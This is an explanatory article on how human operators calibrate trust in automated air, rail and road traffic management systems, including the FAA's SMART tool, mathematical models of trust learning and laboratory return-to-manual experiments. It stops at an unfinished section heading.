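# Trust calibration between human operators and automated traffic management systems in abnormal situations

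## The systems, their supervisors and the meaning of calibrated trust

In automated traffic management, software tracks, predicts and directs the movement of aircraft, trains or road vehicles while air traffic controllers, railway signallers or road operators supervise from a control room. Most of these supervisors work from a display. Software generates much of the information on it and controls some of the traffic's movements. On an ordinary day, an operator can trust the software too much or too little without consequence. In a storm, after a breakdown, or when the software has failed, the same misjudgement can cause hours of delay or, in the air, a collision. Researchers call the match between an operator's trust and the automation's actual capabilities *calibration*.

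The US National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) defines automation as a device or system that does, partly or fully, what a human operator used to do, and ranks automated decisions on ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 7 it acts first and informs the human afterwards. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. The council treats information gathering separately because a computer can filter and calculate a great deal without choosing any action. It also argues for lower levels of automation when the result of an action is uncertain or risky.

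### Conflict alerts, route setting and incident detection

A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are likely to come too close. The computer takes each aircraft's track from radar and other surveillance and projects it forward at the present speed, heading and rate of climb, typically for up to about two minutes. If any two aircraft would pass within set limits both horizontally and vertically, a warning appears on the controller's display. Two airliners flying head-on at the same height, each at 450 knots, close at 15 nautical miles a minute. If the alert comes when they are 30 miles apart, the controller has 100 seconds before they breach the five-mile separation common in en route airspace.

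In those 100 seconds the controller has to notice the alert, judge whether it is true, work out a turn or a change of height and speak it to the pilots. The software does none of this, and it does not always have the information that the controller has. For example, a climbing aircraft may have an instruction to level off 1,000 feet below another. A program that assumes the climb will continue will raise a false alert, one for an event that would not have happened. Looking further ahead gives the controller more time but produces more false alerts, because more aircraft will turn or level off before the predicted conflict.

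Automatic route setting on the railway goes further because it acts. The software holds the timetable, follows each train through detectors in the track and, as a train approaches, requests the route ahead, which means moving the points and clearing the signals. Where two trains need the same junction, the software decides which goes first, using the timetable and rules about delay. That puts it near level 7. A separate safety system, the interlocking, blocks any request that would put two trains on conflicting routes, so a poor decision by the route-setting software normally delays trains by minutes rather than endangering lives. The signaller watches, steps in when the order of trains looks wrong, and can take trains or whole areas back into manual control. The signaller also handles anything the timetable does not contain, such as failed points or a trespasser on the line.

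Road incident detection systems look for changes in traffic flow caused by a crash or a stopped vehicle. The California algorithm, a classic method from the 1970s, uses wire loops in the road surface to measure occupancy, the share of time that a vehicle is over the loop. When something blocks a lane, occupancy rises upstream of the blockage and falls downstream. If occupancy is 40 percent upstream and has fallen from 20 to 10 percent downstream in two minutes, the gap is 30 points, or three quarters of the upstream figure, and the downstream figure has halved. The algorithm raises an alarm if all three quantities exceed their thresholds. Newer systems use radar or video to detect the stopped vehicle directly. After an alarm, the operator usually checks a camera, closes the lane and sends help. Stop-and-go waves in heavy traffic can produce loop readings much like those from a crash, so this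 method also produces false alerts.

All three jobs require people to do something they do badly. The National Research Council lists detecting unexpected, rare events first among controllers' weaknesses, and counts creative problem solving among their strengths. A supervisor of good automation spends most of a shift waiting for a rare event. People in a monitoring role therefore tend to become less reliable as the automation becomes more reliable, according to *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (Shorrock and Straeter, 2004), a report for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation. Faster systems and denser traffic also give them less time to recover from a failure.

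### The FAA's SMART tool

On September 21, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, began using a new kind of tool called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART). It started in a limited mode with flights at the three Washington-area airports: Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington International. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a prelaunch fact sheet, describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems and leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. SMART does not warn of imminent conflicts or control aircraft.

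SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Its AI engine projects where demand will exceed airspace or airport capacity and recommends changes to schedules and routes. According to *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026), FAA staff can consider these changes hours or days in advance. A controller has only a minute or two to respond to a conflict alert, so SMART's users have far more time to question its recommendations, but they also wait longer to find out whether their doubts were justified.

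*FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists at a SMART center in Washington review the data and send scheduling recommendations to the agency's national Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act on them. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) repeats a different account from the New York Times, in which controllers themselves may heed or ignore the advice. Researchers studying trust in SMART need to know which account is right, because the trust that matters most is that of the person who can reject a recommendation. If that person is a local manager, the recommendation arrives with the endorsement of both the SMART specialists and the Command Center, and it may be hard to separate the manager's trust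 in the software from trust in those colleagues.

On November 10, fifty days after the launch, the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 of its en route centers. By the agency's count, SMART had contributed to new routes for 180 flights, which on average were 10 minutes shorter and burned almost 80 gallons less fuel. That is between three and four flights a day. These figures don't measure trust, and the FAA appears to have published no survey of SMART's users and no count of the recommendations that managers declined. Without that count, the 180 reroutes are consistent with managers accepting every recommendation or declining nine in ten.

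Whether controllers were properly prepared to use the tool is also disputed. On launch day Don Beyer, the congressman whose district includes Reagan National, said he had learned that controllers had no say in its design and no training on it before its adoption (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). A conversation with the FAA's administrator later eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). More than two dozen lawmakers nonetheless wrote to the agency on October 9, asking it to suspend the rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, and to give details of a planned 90-day evaluation. The November announcement left the questions on testing and training unanswered (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*).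 Ninety days from the launch would have ended on December 20. The National Research Council had advised in 1998 that new tools should be introduced gradually, with users active in their development and early experience closely monitored. The FAA did start small, but it is hard to tell from what it has released whether it followed the rest of that advice.

### Trust, and what operators do with it

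*Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, in this case the automation, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See use calibration to mean the correspondence between that trust and the automation's capabilities. Trust that exceeds what the capabilities warrant is overtrust, and trust that falls short is undertrust, which they call distrust.

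Operators' trust in automation is distinct from how they use it. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), sorted behaviour into use, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, for example by failing to monitor it. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, as when an operator silences an alarm that has been wrong too often. They added abuse, in which managers and designers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and undertrust tends to produce disuse, but trust does not fully determine behaviour. A signaller with forty trains to handle may leave route setting switched on despite thinking poorly of it. A controller may answer every conflict alert because the rules require it. Researchers therefore cannot measure trust just by counting responses,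 or operators' behaviour just by giving them a trust questionnaire.

Both of these works mostly use "reliance" in a broad sense. Later researchers on warnings, especially the engineering psychologist Joachim Meyer, divided this into reliance in a narrow sense and compliance. Reliance in the narrow sense is leaving a task to the automation, or taking its silence to mean that all is well, as when a controller stops scanning part of the display because no alert has sounded. Compliance is acting on an alert or a recommendation, as when a controller turns an aircraft because an alert has sounded. The two can change separately, since missed conflicts give controllers a reason to rely less and false alerts give them a reason to comply less. Whether false alerts make controllers ignore true ones is among the most contested questions in the field.

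Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information on which people base trust. Performance is what the automation does and how well. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers meant it for. A signaller who has watched the software handle a junction correctly for a year has evidence of performance. One who knows that it prioritises trains by the timetable has some understanding of process, and can foresee trouble on a day when the timetable no longer applies, even if the software has never failed before. There is disagreement about whether reliability or this kind of understanding matters more to trust.

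Calibrated trust has long been an official aim of the organisations that run traffic control. Shorrock and Straeter list trust first among seven factors that decide whether automation suits the controller, and state that neither mistrust nor complacency is desirable. They name the system's reliability and the transparency of its functions as sources of trust. To aim for the right level of trust, somebody must know what the automation can do, which is harder to establish than it sounds.

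### Reliability, stability and the competence of a decision

In research on trust, reliability usually means the share of cases in which the automation does its task correctly. Engineers use the word more narrowly. Shorrock and Straeter, following the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, define the reliability of equipment as the probability that it performs its intended function satisfactorily for a prescribed time under stipulated conditions. For software, which does not wear out, reliability means compliance with the specification. A program can therefore be perfectly reliable in the engineer's sense and still contribute to an accident if its developers specified the wrong thing or did not anticipate the situation it was running in.

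A single reliability figure also hides variation. The National Research Council urges extreme caution with figures such as .997 because they estimate an average, can have very large uncertainty, and come from analyses that omit unforeseen events. The council gives the example of a construction worker whose backhoe cut the power to the air traffic facility that handles approaches to New York.

Stability is the degree to which automation behaves the same way over time and across conditions. Two incident-detection systems might each classify 95 percent of cases correctly over a year. One scores 95 percent in all conditions. The other scores 99 percent in ordinary traffic and 55 percent in disrupted traffic, which accounts for one case in eleven. An operator who trusts each system to be right 95 times in 100 is always well calibrated to the stable one, but undertrusts the unstable one by 4 points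 in ordinary traffic and overtrusts it by 40 points in disrupted traffic. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. With good resolution, the operator's trust in the unstable system would fall as soon as traffic was disrupted.

A decision is competent if it was a good one for the traffic at the time. Route-setting software that always gives a junction to the train scheduled first is stable and does what its designers specified, but its decision is poor when that train is a slow freight running late with a full express behind it. Competence is easier to judge for conflict alerts, because two aircraft either would have come too close or would not. No such fact determines the right order of trains. Some choices are better than others, but experienced signallers may disagree about which, and the same is true of SMART's recommendations.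 A claim that such a system is "90 percent reliable" therefore depends on who judged its decisions.

### Abnormal situations, and failures that show and do not show

In an abnormal situation, traffic may be disrupted while the automation works properly, the automation may fail in ordinary traffic, or both may happen together. A failure is announced if a message, an alarm or an obvious loss of function alerts the operator, and silent if nothing does and the display looks the same as before.

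When traffic is disrupted, calibrated trust has to be selective. If a freight train breaks down at a junction in the morning peak, the route-setting software still has every train's position right and works as designed, but the timetable it follows is out of date. It may hold the junction for a train that somebody has cancelled without updating the system. The signaller should stop trusting the software to choose the order of trains, but should still trust it to set routes where order is not in question. Dropping the automation altogether would also be a miscalibration, and a harmful one, because the signaller would then have to set every route by hand at the worst moment of the morning.

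Automation can also fail while the traffic is ordinary. If the display shows that the conflict alert is unavailable, the controller should stop trusting the alert immediately but trust the radar picture as much as before, unless the two share a fault. If instead one aircraft drops out of the alert's calculations but remains on the display, the controller gets no cue that anything is wrong. Calibration is defined by the match between trust and reliability, so the controller overtrusts the alert from that moment, however sensible the reasons for trusting it. Overtrust in this sense does not imply blame. In such a case, calibrated trust can require only that the controller has already formed the habit of treating the alert as a backup to their own scan of the traffic and never taking the absence of an alert as proof that there is no conflict.

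Whether a failure is silent depends on the function as well as the fault. Shorrock and Straeter describe disturbances that range from spurious or erroneous output to total loss of function. In route setting, total loss is usually the easiest to notice, because a train soon stops at a red signal. But a conflict alert that has stopped working completely looks the same as one with no conflicts to report, unless the designers have added a separate indicator to show that it is running.

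Traffic disruption and automation failure often coincide because one cause produces both. Heavy snow slows traffic on a motorway and stops the sensors from working properly, so a car stopped in a live lane raises no alert. If traffic is disrupted for one hour in a hundred and the automation fails for one hour in a thousand, the two would coincide for one hour in 100,000 if they were independent. If half of all failures happen during disruption, they coincide for one hour in 2,000. Calibrated trust would require the road operator to suspect the sensors because of the snow, before any sign of a fault, and to look for stopped cars by camera, patrol and telephone when all three are already busy.

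A failure can also cause the disruption. On November 13, 2026, three days after the SMART announcement, the FAA halted departures nationwide for about five hours. CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026) cites sources who blamed an update to the network that connects the air traffic control system, which led to a reboot, a crash and an outage. Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) carries the FAA's own explanation, which was a flood of data from two sites. The FAA ruled out SMART as the cause, according to Ryan's *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Even after an obvious outage like this one, operators still have to work out which of their other tools they can trust. The crash would have been no reason for a manager to trust SMART's forecasting method less, but it would have been reasonable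 to ask whether its 200 data streams were still up to date.

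## Models of how operators learn a system's reliability

An operator deciding which tools to trust after an outage can draw on how each tool has behaved and on some understanding of how it works. Formal models of trust deal mostly with past behaviour, describing how each success or failure changes a person's trust. Researchers can use them to estimate how long an attentive operator will keep overtrusting automation that has got worse. The earliest of these models came from experiments on a simulated factory.

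### Trust and self-confidence in a pasteurisation plant

In the 1980s Bonnie Muir applied ideas about trust between people to machines. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) sets out her equations. In the simplest, trust is the sum of three expectations: that the natural and social order will persist, that the machine is technically competent, and that it will meet its responsibilities to the user. Muir also expected people to base their trust first on a machine's predictability, later on its dependability and finally on faith in it. Predictability, dependability and faith are still hard to measure, so her equations are more useful for describing what trust consists of than for calculating it.

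Muir and Moray (1996) tested these ideas on a simulated pasteurisation plant, which participants could run by automatic control or by hand. Participants rejected automation they distrusted and used automation they trusted, monitoring it less the more they trusted it. Trust developed in the reverse of the predicted order, with faith mattering early and predictability late. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* explains that participants had read a description of the automation's purpose before they had seen it do anything. Traffic staff who receive a new tool with a briefing and no track record are in much the same position.

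Lee and Moray (1992) measured how trust changes over time. Their participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. The equation that came out of this work is

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁[P(t) + φ₂P(t−1)] + A₂[F(t) + φ₃F(t−1)] + a(t)

Here T(t) is trust on trial t, P is the plant's performance (output divided by input), F records whether a fault occurred, and a(t) is random noise. The A terms are weights, and the φ terms determine how much of the previous trial carries over. Suppose φ₁ is 0.8 and a fault has just lowered trust by one point. Leaving the other terms aside, trust is still 0.8 of a point lower after one more trial, and about a third of a point lower after five. Lee and See call this effect inertia. Trust lags behind the automation both when it fails and when it recovers. Rodriguez Rodriguez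 and colleagues point out that the equation needs measures of performance and faults specific to this plant, and that it adds its terms together without justification.

Trust alone did not explain when people switched to manual control. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, added participants' confidence in their own ability to run the plant. A model combining trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9 to 86.5 percent of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers. These figures are high for a model of behaviour, but they include variance explained by the individual biases, so they overstate what trust and self-confidence explain alone.

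In Gao and Lee's (2006) model, the operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, and the operator changes mode only when that difference passes a threshold in either direction. For example, an operator with self-confidence of 0.85 and a threshold of 0.05 takes over from the automation when trust falls below 0.80 and turns it back on only when trust rises above 0.90. Between those values the operator stays in the current mode, so of two operators with identical trust and self-confidence, one may be using the automation while the other is in manual control.

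*Cognitive Modeling of Automation Adaptation in a Time Critical Task* (Morita, Miwa and colleagues, 2020) models an experiment in which 63 people kept a moving circle on a winding line, by hand or with automatic steering. The experimenters set the success rate of each mode between 30 and 70 percent. Participants used the automation more when its success rate was higher and when their own was lower. A signaller's decision to take over from automatic route setting should therefore depend partly on how well the signaller expects to do by hand, and disruption can lower both that expectation and trust in the software at the same time.

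Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir reviewed 101 papers and 127 studies, according to Sheridan's *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019). They divided trust into dispositional trust, which a person brings to automation in general; situational trust, which varies with conditions such as weather or workload; and learned trust, which comes from experience of a particular system. In a mathematical model, dispositional trust sets the starting value and experience updates it. Situational trust is harder to include because, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues note, it can change quickly for reasons that are unrelated to the automation's performance and difficult to observe. It is also the type of trust that abnormal situations affect most directly.

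### The error-correction rule and the Bayesian learner

Learned trust can be reduced to one judgement: how likely the automation is to be right next time. The simplest model of how that judgement changes is an error-correction rule that psychologists call the delta rule:

T ← T + α(x − T)

T is trust, expressed as a probability. The outcome x is 1 if the automation succeeds and 0 if it fails. The learning rate α is the share of the gap between T and x that the person closes after each outcome. Gao and Lee's equation for trust has the same form, with the operator's current belief about the automation's capability in place of x.

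Suppose the learning rate α is 0.05 and trust stands at 0.95. One failure lowers trust by 0.05 × 0.95, to about 0.90. The next success raises it by only 0.05 × 0.10, or half a percentage point. It takes about 13 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.95. Researchers often remark that trust in automation is hard to build and easy to lose. The delta rule produces this pattern even if people have no special dislike of machine errors, because a failure of trusted automation is more surprising than a success. When people trust automation very little, a single success changes their trust more than a failure does.

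A higher learning rate lets trust adjust faster to a real change in reliability, but it also makes trust react more to chance failures. If the automation's reliability falls from 95 to 55 percent, a person with a learning rate of 0.05 needs about 14 outcomes, on average, to get halfway to the new level. A person with a rate of 0.4 needs fewer than two, but in normal operation a single chance failure will lower that person's trust from 0.95 to 0.57. Trust changes after each outcome under this rule, so the time needed to adjust depends on how often outcomes occur. A signaller at a busy junction might see 14 routing decisions in half an hour, while a controller might wait months for 14 real conflicts.

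A Bayesian learner, in the version that trust researchers have mostly used, assumes that the automation has one fixed reliability and treats every past outcome as equally good evidence about it. Trust is then

(p + successes) / (p + q + all outcomes)

where p and q express the person's belief before the first outcome, as if they had already seen p successes and q failures. After 950 successes and 50 failures the starting belief hardly matters and trust is 0.95. One more failure lowers it to 0.949. In effect, this learner follows the delta rule with a learning rate that keeps shrinking, from about 0.05 at the twentieth outcome to 0.001 after a thousand.

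That is the best way to learn if reliability is fixed. If reliability drops to 55 percent after those thousand outcomes, the Bayesian learner's trust will still be about 0.94 after 20 more outcomes, while that of the delta-rule learner with a rate of 0.05 will have fallen to about 0.69. The more good experience a Bayesian operator of this kind has, the longer they overtrust automation that has deteriorated. This happens because they assume reliability is fixed; a Bayesian who allowed for change would also give old evidence less weight.

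### A comparison of models on 240 students

In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested which of these rules people follow. They reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships on a maritime surveillance display with help from an automated aid. In each round, the student chose one of six classifications, saw the aid's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the correct answer and used a slider to estimate the probability that the aid would be right next time. The researchers analysed data from 240 students, after excluding 20 who seemed not to be engaging with the slider.

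The aid's reliability changed without warning. In the first experiment, it was 90 percent for one group and 60 percent for another over the first 40 decisions, then 75 percent for both. In the second, it alternated between 95 and 55 percent every 40 decisions for two groups and stayed at 75 percent for a third. In the third experiment, it began at 90 percent, fell to 70, 50 or 30 percent for 40 decisions, and returned to 90. On average, the students' judgements moved towards the true reliability but never fully caught up with it. The aid's most recent result strongly affected these judgements.

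The researchers fitted eight models to each student's sequence of judgements:

| Model | How the person arrives at a judgement |
| --- | --- |
| Static Bayesian | Averages all outcomes equally |
| Delta rule | Corrects by a fixed share of each surprise |
| Two-speed delta rule | Keeps a slow and a fast estimate, and uses the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold |
| Memory sampling (three versions) | Recalls one or a few past outcomes, or what followed similar recent sequences |
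| "If it ain't broke" | Keeps the same estimate until the evidence against it is strong, then changes it in a step |
| No updating | Never changes the estimate |

The comparison used a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The two-speed delta rule came first in seven of the eight experimental conditions. It came second in the eighth, where it would have come first if one student with unusual responses had been excluded. The static Bayesian model did poorly because it cannot give recent outcomes extra weight.

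For the group that started at 90 percent, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow learning rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. If both estimates start at 0.90, one failure lowers the slow one to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The gap between them is just under the threshold, so the person still reports 0.87. A second failure lowers the estimates to 0.85 and 0.38, the gap passes the threshold, and reported trust drops to 0.38. One success then narrows the gap enough for the person to return to the slow estimate of 0.85. A person who learns this way ignores an isolated error and reacts sharply to two in a row, but the next success may reassure them too easily, since a success is still slightly more likely than not even if the automation has deteriorated to 55 percent.

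The best-fitting model varied widely between students. For 83 percent of them, one model fit clearly better than the rest. Depending on the condition, that model was one of the two delta rules for 26 to 61 percent of these students, "if it ain't broke" for 9 to 37 percent, and the static Bayesian model for at most 9 percent. In the condition with the smallest drop in reliability, the model with no learning fit 47 percent best. A display that estimated operators' trust from an average learning curve would therefore be wrong about many of them.

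These students had better conditions for learning than almost any traffic operator. They had one task, immediate feedback after every decision and an aid whose reliability stayed constant for at least 40 decisions at a time. Their judgements still lagged behind changes in the aid's reliability, which suggests that operators with less feedback will lag further. The result is weaker evidence of which rule experienced controllers follow, because the students made at most 160 decisions. Strickland and colleagues suggest that experts, who have made thousands, may come closer to "if it ain't broke", updating their beliefs only after a notable event. The study also modelled only what the students believed about the aid, leaving for later work how those beliefs lead them to accept or reject its advice.

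### Why average reliability misleads

All the learning rules above produce a single estimate of reliability, which cannot be accurate for both normal and abnormal traffic if the automation's reliability differs between them. Suppose the automation makes the right decision 99 percent of the time in normal traffic and 70 percent of the time in the 1 percent of cases that are abnormal. Its average reliability is 0.99 × 99 + 0.01 × 70, or 98.7 percent. An operator who is right 85 percent of the time in both conditions should accept the automation's decisions in normal traffic and overrule them in abnormal cases. An operator guided only by the 98.7 percent average would accept them in both.

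Over 10,000 decisions, an operator who always accepts the system's output makes 129 errors, 30 of them in the 100 abnormal cases. Overruling the system only in the abnormal cases, where errors are likely to do the most harm, cuts those 30 errors to 15. But overall accuracy rises only from 98.7 to 98.9 percent, so a study that scored operators on average accuracy would barely detect the improvement.

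To get that benefit, the operator needs strong evidence that a case is abnormal. Overruling gains 15 points of accuracy if the case is abnormal and loses 14 if it is normal, so it improves accuracy on average only when the chance that the case is abnormal is above about 48 percent. Since only one case in a hundred is abnormal, a cue must be about 92 times as common in abnormal cases as in normal ones to justify overruling by itself. A notice that the junction's points have failed could easily meet that standard, but a hunch that something looks odd rarely will. Weaker evidence is enough if errors in abnormal cases are more serious, or once a disruption is under way, because the next case is then likely to be abnormal too.

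Learning from outcomes would usually be too slow to help. An operator who enters the disruption with trust of 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.05 must see about 13 outcomes, on average, before trust falls below 0.85, the level at which overruling the automation begins to look sensible. By then the automation will have made about four wrong decisions, and a short disruption may be over.

Operators can also be told in advance when the automation is less reliable. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, tested this with air traffic controllers whose conflict-detection tool was very reliable in normal situations but less so when certain aircraft left their flight plans. Controllers who were told this trusted the tool less in those scenarios, so their trust better matched its reliability. However, they also reported more conflicts, both real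 and false, and performed no better overall than controllers who had not been told.

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, had a more encouraging result with 16 FAA staff who were new to traffic flow work. The participants rerouted flights around storms with a tool that recommended routes. When it gave a single recommendation, the more reliable version of the tool picked the best route for four flights out of five, and the less reliable version never did. Half the participants learned how the tool produced its recommendations and when they were likely to be poor. This group chose better routes than the others under high workload, but the two groups did about equally well under low workload, when everyone had time to check the alternatives. The evidence is suggestive at most, since each group had only eight people.

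The same report warns against giving users only a reliability percentage. It cites an earlier experiment in which some people who were told how reliable a tool was agreed with it at about that rate. If a tool is right 80 percent of the time in a two-way choice, a user who agrees with it on a random 80 percent of occasions will be right 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a user who accepts every recommendation will be right 80 percent of the time. Knowing the tool's reliability made these people perform worse because they had no way to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

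### Why an accurate system can produce mostly false alerts

Because real conflicts are rare, most conflict alerts can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose the software assesses 10,000 encounters between aircraft, of which 10 are real conflicts. If it detects 95 percent of the real conflicts and gives a false alert in 1 percent of the other encounters, it produces on average 9.5 true alerts and about 100 false ones. Only about 9 percent of the alerts are true, although the software classifies about 99 percent of the encounters correctly.

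The system is far more reliable when it gives no alert than when it gives one. Among the roughly 9,890 encounters with no alert, the expected number of missed conflicts is 0.5, or about one in 20,000. Calibrated trust therefore requires at least two estimates, one for compliance and one for reliance. A delta-rule learner who counts every encounter will reach a trust level of about 0.99, while one who counts only the alerts will reach about 0.09. Both have learned correctly from the encounters they counted, and a questionnaire item about trust in "the system" could record either figure.

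Controllers can have good reason to check an alert even when it is probably false. If each check takes ten seconds, the hundred false alerts take about 17 minutes in total, which is little time for catching nine or ten conflicts. The real burden may be greater, because each interruption also takes attention from other aircraft. Operational records are needed to establish how controllers actually respond to frequent false alerts.

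The share of alerts that are true also changes when traffic is disrupted. If a storm raises the number of real conflicts tenfold, to 100 in 10,000 encounters, the same software gives 95 true alerts and 99 false ones, so nearly half of its alerts are true. A controller who has learned from quiet days that most alerts are false would then trust them too little. But storms also send aircraft off their expected paths, which can make the software's projections worse. If the false alert rate rises to 5 percent, the share of true alerts falls to 16 percent. Whether a controller should comply more or less readily in bad weather therefore depends on how both the traffic and the software's errors change.

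Real alert systems may do better than the 9 percent in this example. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, cite an estimate that 62 percent of US conflict alerts in en route airspace, and 44 percent of those nearer airports, needed no intervention by the controller. They distinguish false alarms, in which the software sounds an alert although its threshold has not been crossed, from nuisance alarms, in which it correctly detects a crossed threshold but nobody needs to act. Two aircraft turning onto parallel approaches can trigger a nuisance alarm because they briefly point at each other. An engineer might score that alert as a success and a controller as a failure. The value of x in the delta rule would then differ between them, and their trust would diverge even though they had watched the same software.

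### Causes, and feedback that never arrives

The learning rules also treat every failure alike, whatever its cause. If route-setting software with an out-of-date timetable makes ten poor decisions in a row, a delta-rule learner with a learning rate of 0.05 would lower its trust from 0.95 to 0.57 and apply that figure to everything the software does. A signaller who understands the cause would distrust only the software's choice of which train goes first. Understanding the cause can also justify a faster loss of trust. A controller who discovers from one example that the conflict alert leaves out aircraft without a certain piece of equipment is justified in no longer relying on the alert for any such aircraft.

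The pasteurisation experiments support this point. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and that trust recovered from a lasting fault once participants understood it and could work around it. A fault in one automatic controller also did not reduce trust in similar but independent controllers. People evidently keep separate estimates for separate functions, so a realistic model needs many values of T. This worsens the shortage of evidence, because a signaller who judged 20 junctions separately in five kinds of disruption would need 100 estimates, most of them based on few outcomes or none. The signaller can fill the gaps only by understanding something of how the software works.

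Sheridan lists statistical reliability and understandability as separate attributes of trustworthy automation, and argues that their relative importance depends entirely on the context. For the mechanism that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, he considers reliability critical and nearly everything else irrelevant, since no human has to intervene. Conflict alerts and route setting depend on a person who can intervene, so by the same reasoning understandability should matter more for them. Sheridan presents his argument as a hypothesis and gives no data.

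The models also assume that operators get feedback. The delta rule cannot change T without a value of x, and operators often never get one. Lee and See point out that people can observe automation that provides information even when they are not relying on it, but can observe automation that takes action only when they let it act. The operator in the earlier example has self-confidence of 0.85, takes over when trust falls below 0.80, and returns to the automation when trust rises above 0.90. With a learning rate of 0.05, four failures in a row reduce trust from 0.95 to 0.77, and the operator switches to manual. Sixteen successes would restore enough trust to switch back, but the operator cannot observe any while the automation is off. The software might therefore remain unused for months even if it were repaired that afternoon.

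This loop may explain why, as Lee and See report, automation with low initial reliability continues to receive less trust and less use after it has improved. The delta rule alone cannot explain this, because under it first impressions should fade quickly. With a learning rate of 0.05, the starting value has a weight of less than 1 percent after 100 outcomes. But first impressions can last if they lead people to stop using the automation. Because of this risk, Woroch and colleagues gave their participants no way to turn the tool off.

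Acting on an alert can also destroy the evidence of whether it was correct. If a controller turns an aircraft after an alert and nothing happens, the alert may have prevented a collision or may have been false. Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020), in *ATC Signaling Systems*, add that when a controller has already dealt with a conflict before the alert sounds, the controller may regard the alert as false even though the danger was real. Suppose this happens with eight in ten of the true alerts in the earlier example. Only about two of the 109 alerts would then concern a conflict the controller had not already dealt with, and a skilled controller would have more reason to think poorly of the software than an unskilled one. A rejected recommendation leaves even less evidence, since nobody flies the route that a traffic manager has declined.

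Overtrust can persist because it reduces monitoring. In Lee's fourth experiment, participants monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators watched trusted automation less. An operator who checks less often notices fewer failures and takes the unnoticed ones for successes. If automation is 95 percent reliable but the operator notices only one failure in five, the delta rule takes average trust to 0.99. The operator is learning normally, but from a record that is missing most of the failures. Silent failures enter that record only if the operator happens to be checking when they occur.

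## Laboratory experiments with students in simulated air traffic control

A silent failure in a working control room may go unnoticed, but in a laboratory, researchers choose in advance which conflict the software will miss and can time how long a participant takes to notice and step in. They call this takeover from failed automation a *return to manual*. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have run a series of these experiments, training undergraduates and other volunteers in a simplified version of the controller's job.

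### Two degrees of automation and six missed conflicts

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested 204 students. Each student accepted aircraft entering a sector, prevented conflicts within it and handed the aircraft off as they left. The display showed about eight aircraft at a time. After training and half an hour of manual practice, the students worked through three half-hour scenarios, each with ten conflicts.

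The two groups differed in their degree of automation, or how much of the task the software did. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. The student judged whether the pair would pass within five miles of each other and, if so, clicked on both aircraft, which made one climb 1,000 feet. For the other half, the software found the conflicts, ordered the climb itself and recorded it in a log. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts. The failures were silent, since the display still showed the automation as active. Every three minutes, the task paused while students rated their trust, workload, fatigue and engagement from 1 to 10.

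Students with the higher degree of automation trusted it more, by 0.95 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average student in that group trusted the automation more than about 83 percent of the other group did. They also took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts that the automation had missed. Two airliners closing head-on at 15 nautical miles a minute would get three nautical miles closer in that time. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of missed conflicts they caught.

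The experiment shows that the two groups' trust differed, but not which group's trust was closer to being right. The higher-degree group did not necessarily overtrust its automation, even though both versions missed the same conflicts. The lower-degree version also highlighted 18 pairs of aircraft that would come close without breaching the limit. If it highlighted nothing else, only 24 of its 42 highlighted pairs, or 57 percent, were real conflicts. Its users got less information and had more work left to do, so they had some reason to think it less helpful. In addition, no point on the 1-to-10 trust scale corresponds to 80 percent reliability.

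The experiment also does not show that trust caused the delay. Griffiths and colleagues assigned students to the groups at random, so the degree of automation almost certainly caused it, but could have done so without affecting trust. The lower-degree group also had to resolve the other 24 conflicts by hand, so it had far more practice by the time a failure occurred. That group also intervened more often when aircraft were not in conflict. People who need less evidence before they act will also respond faster to real conflicts, however much they trust the software.

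### Whether rising trust helps or harms recovery

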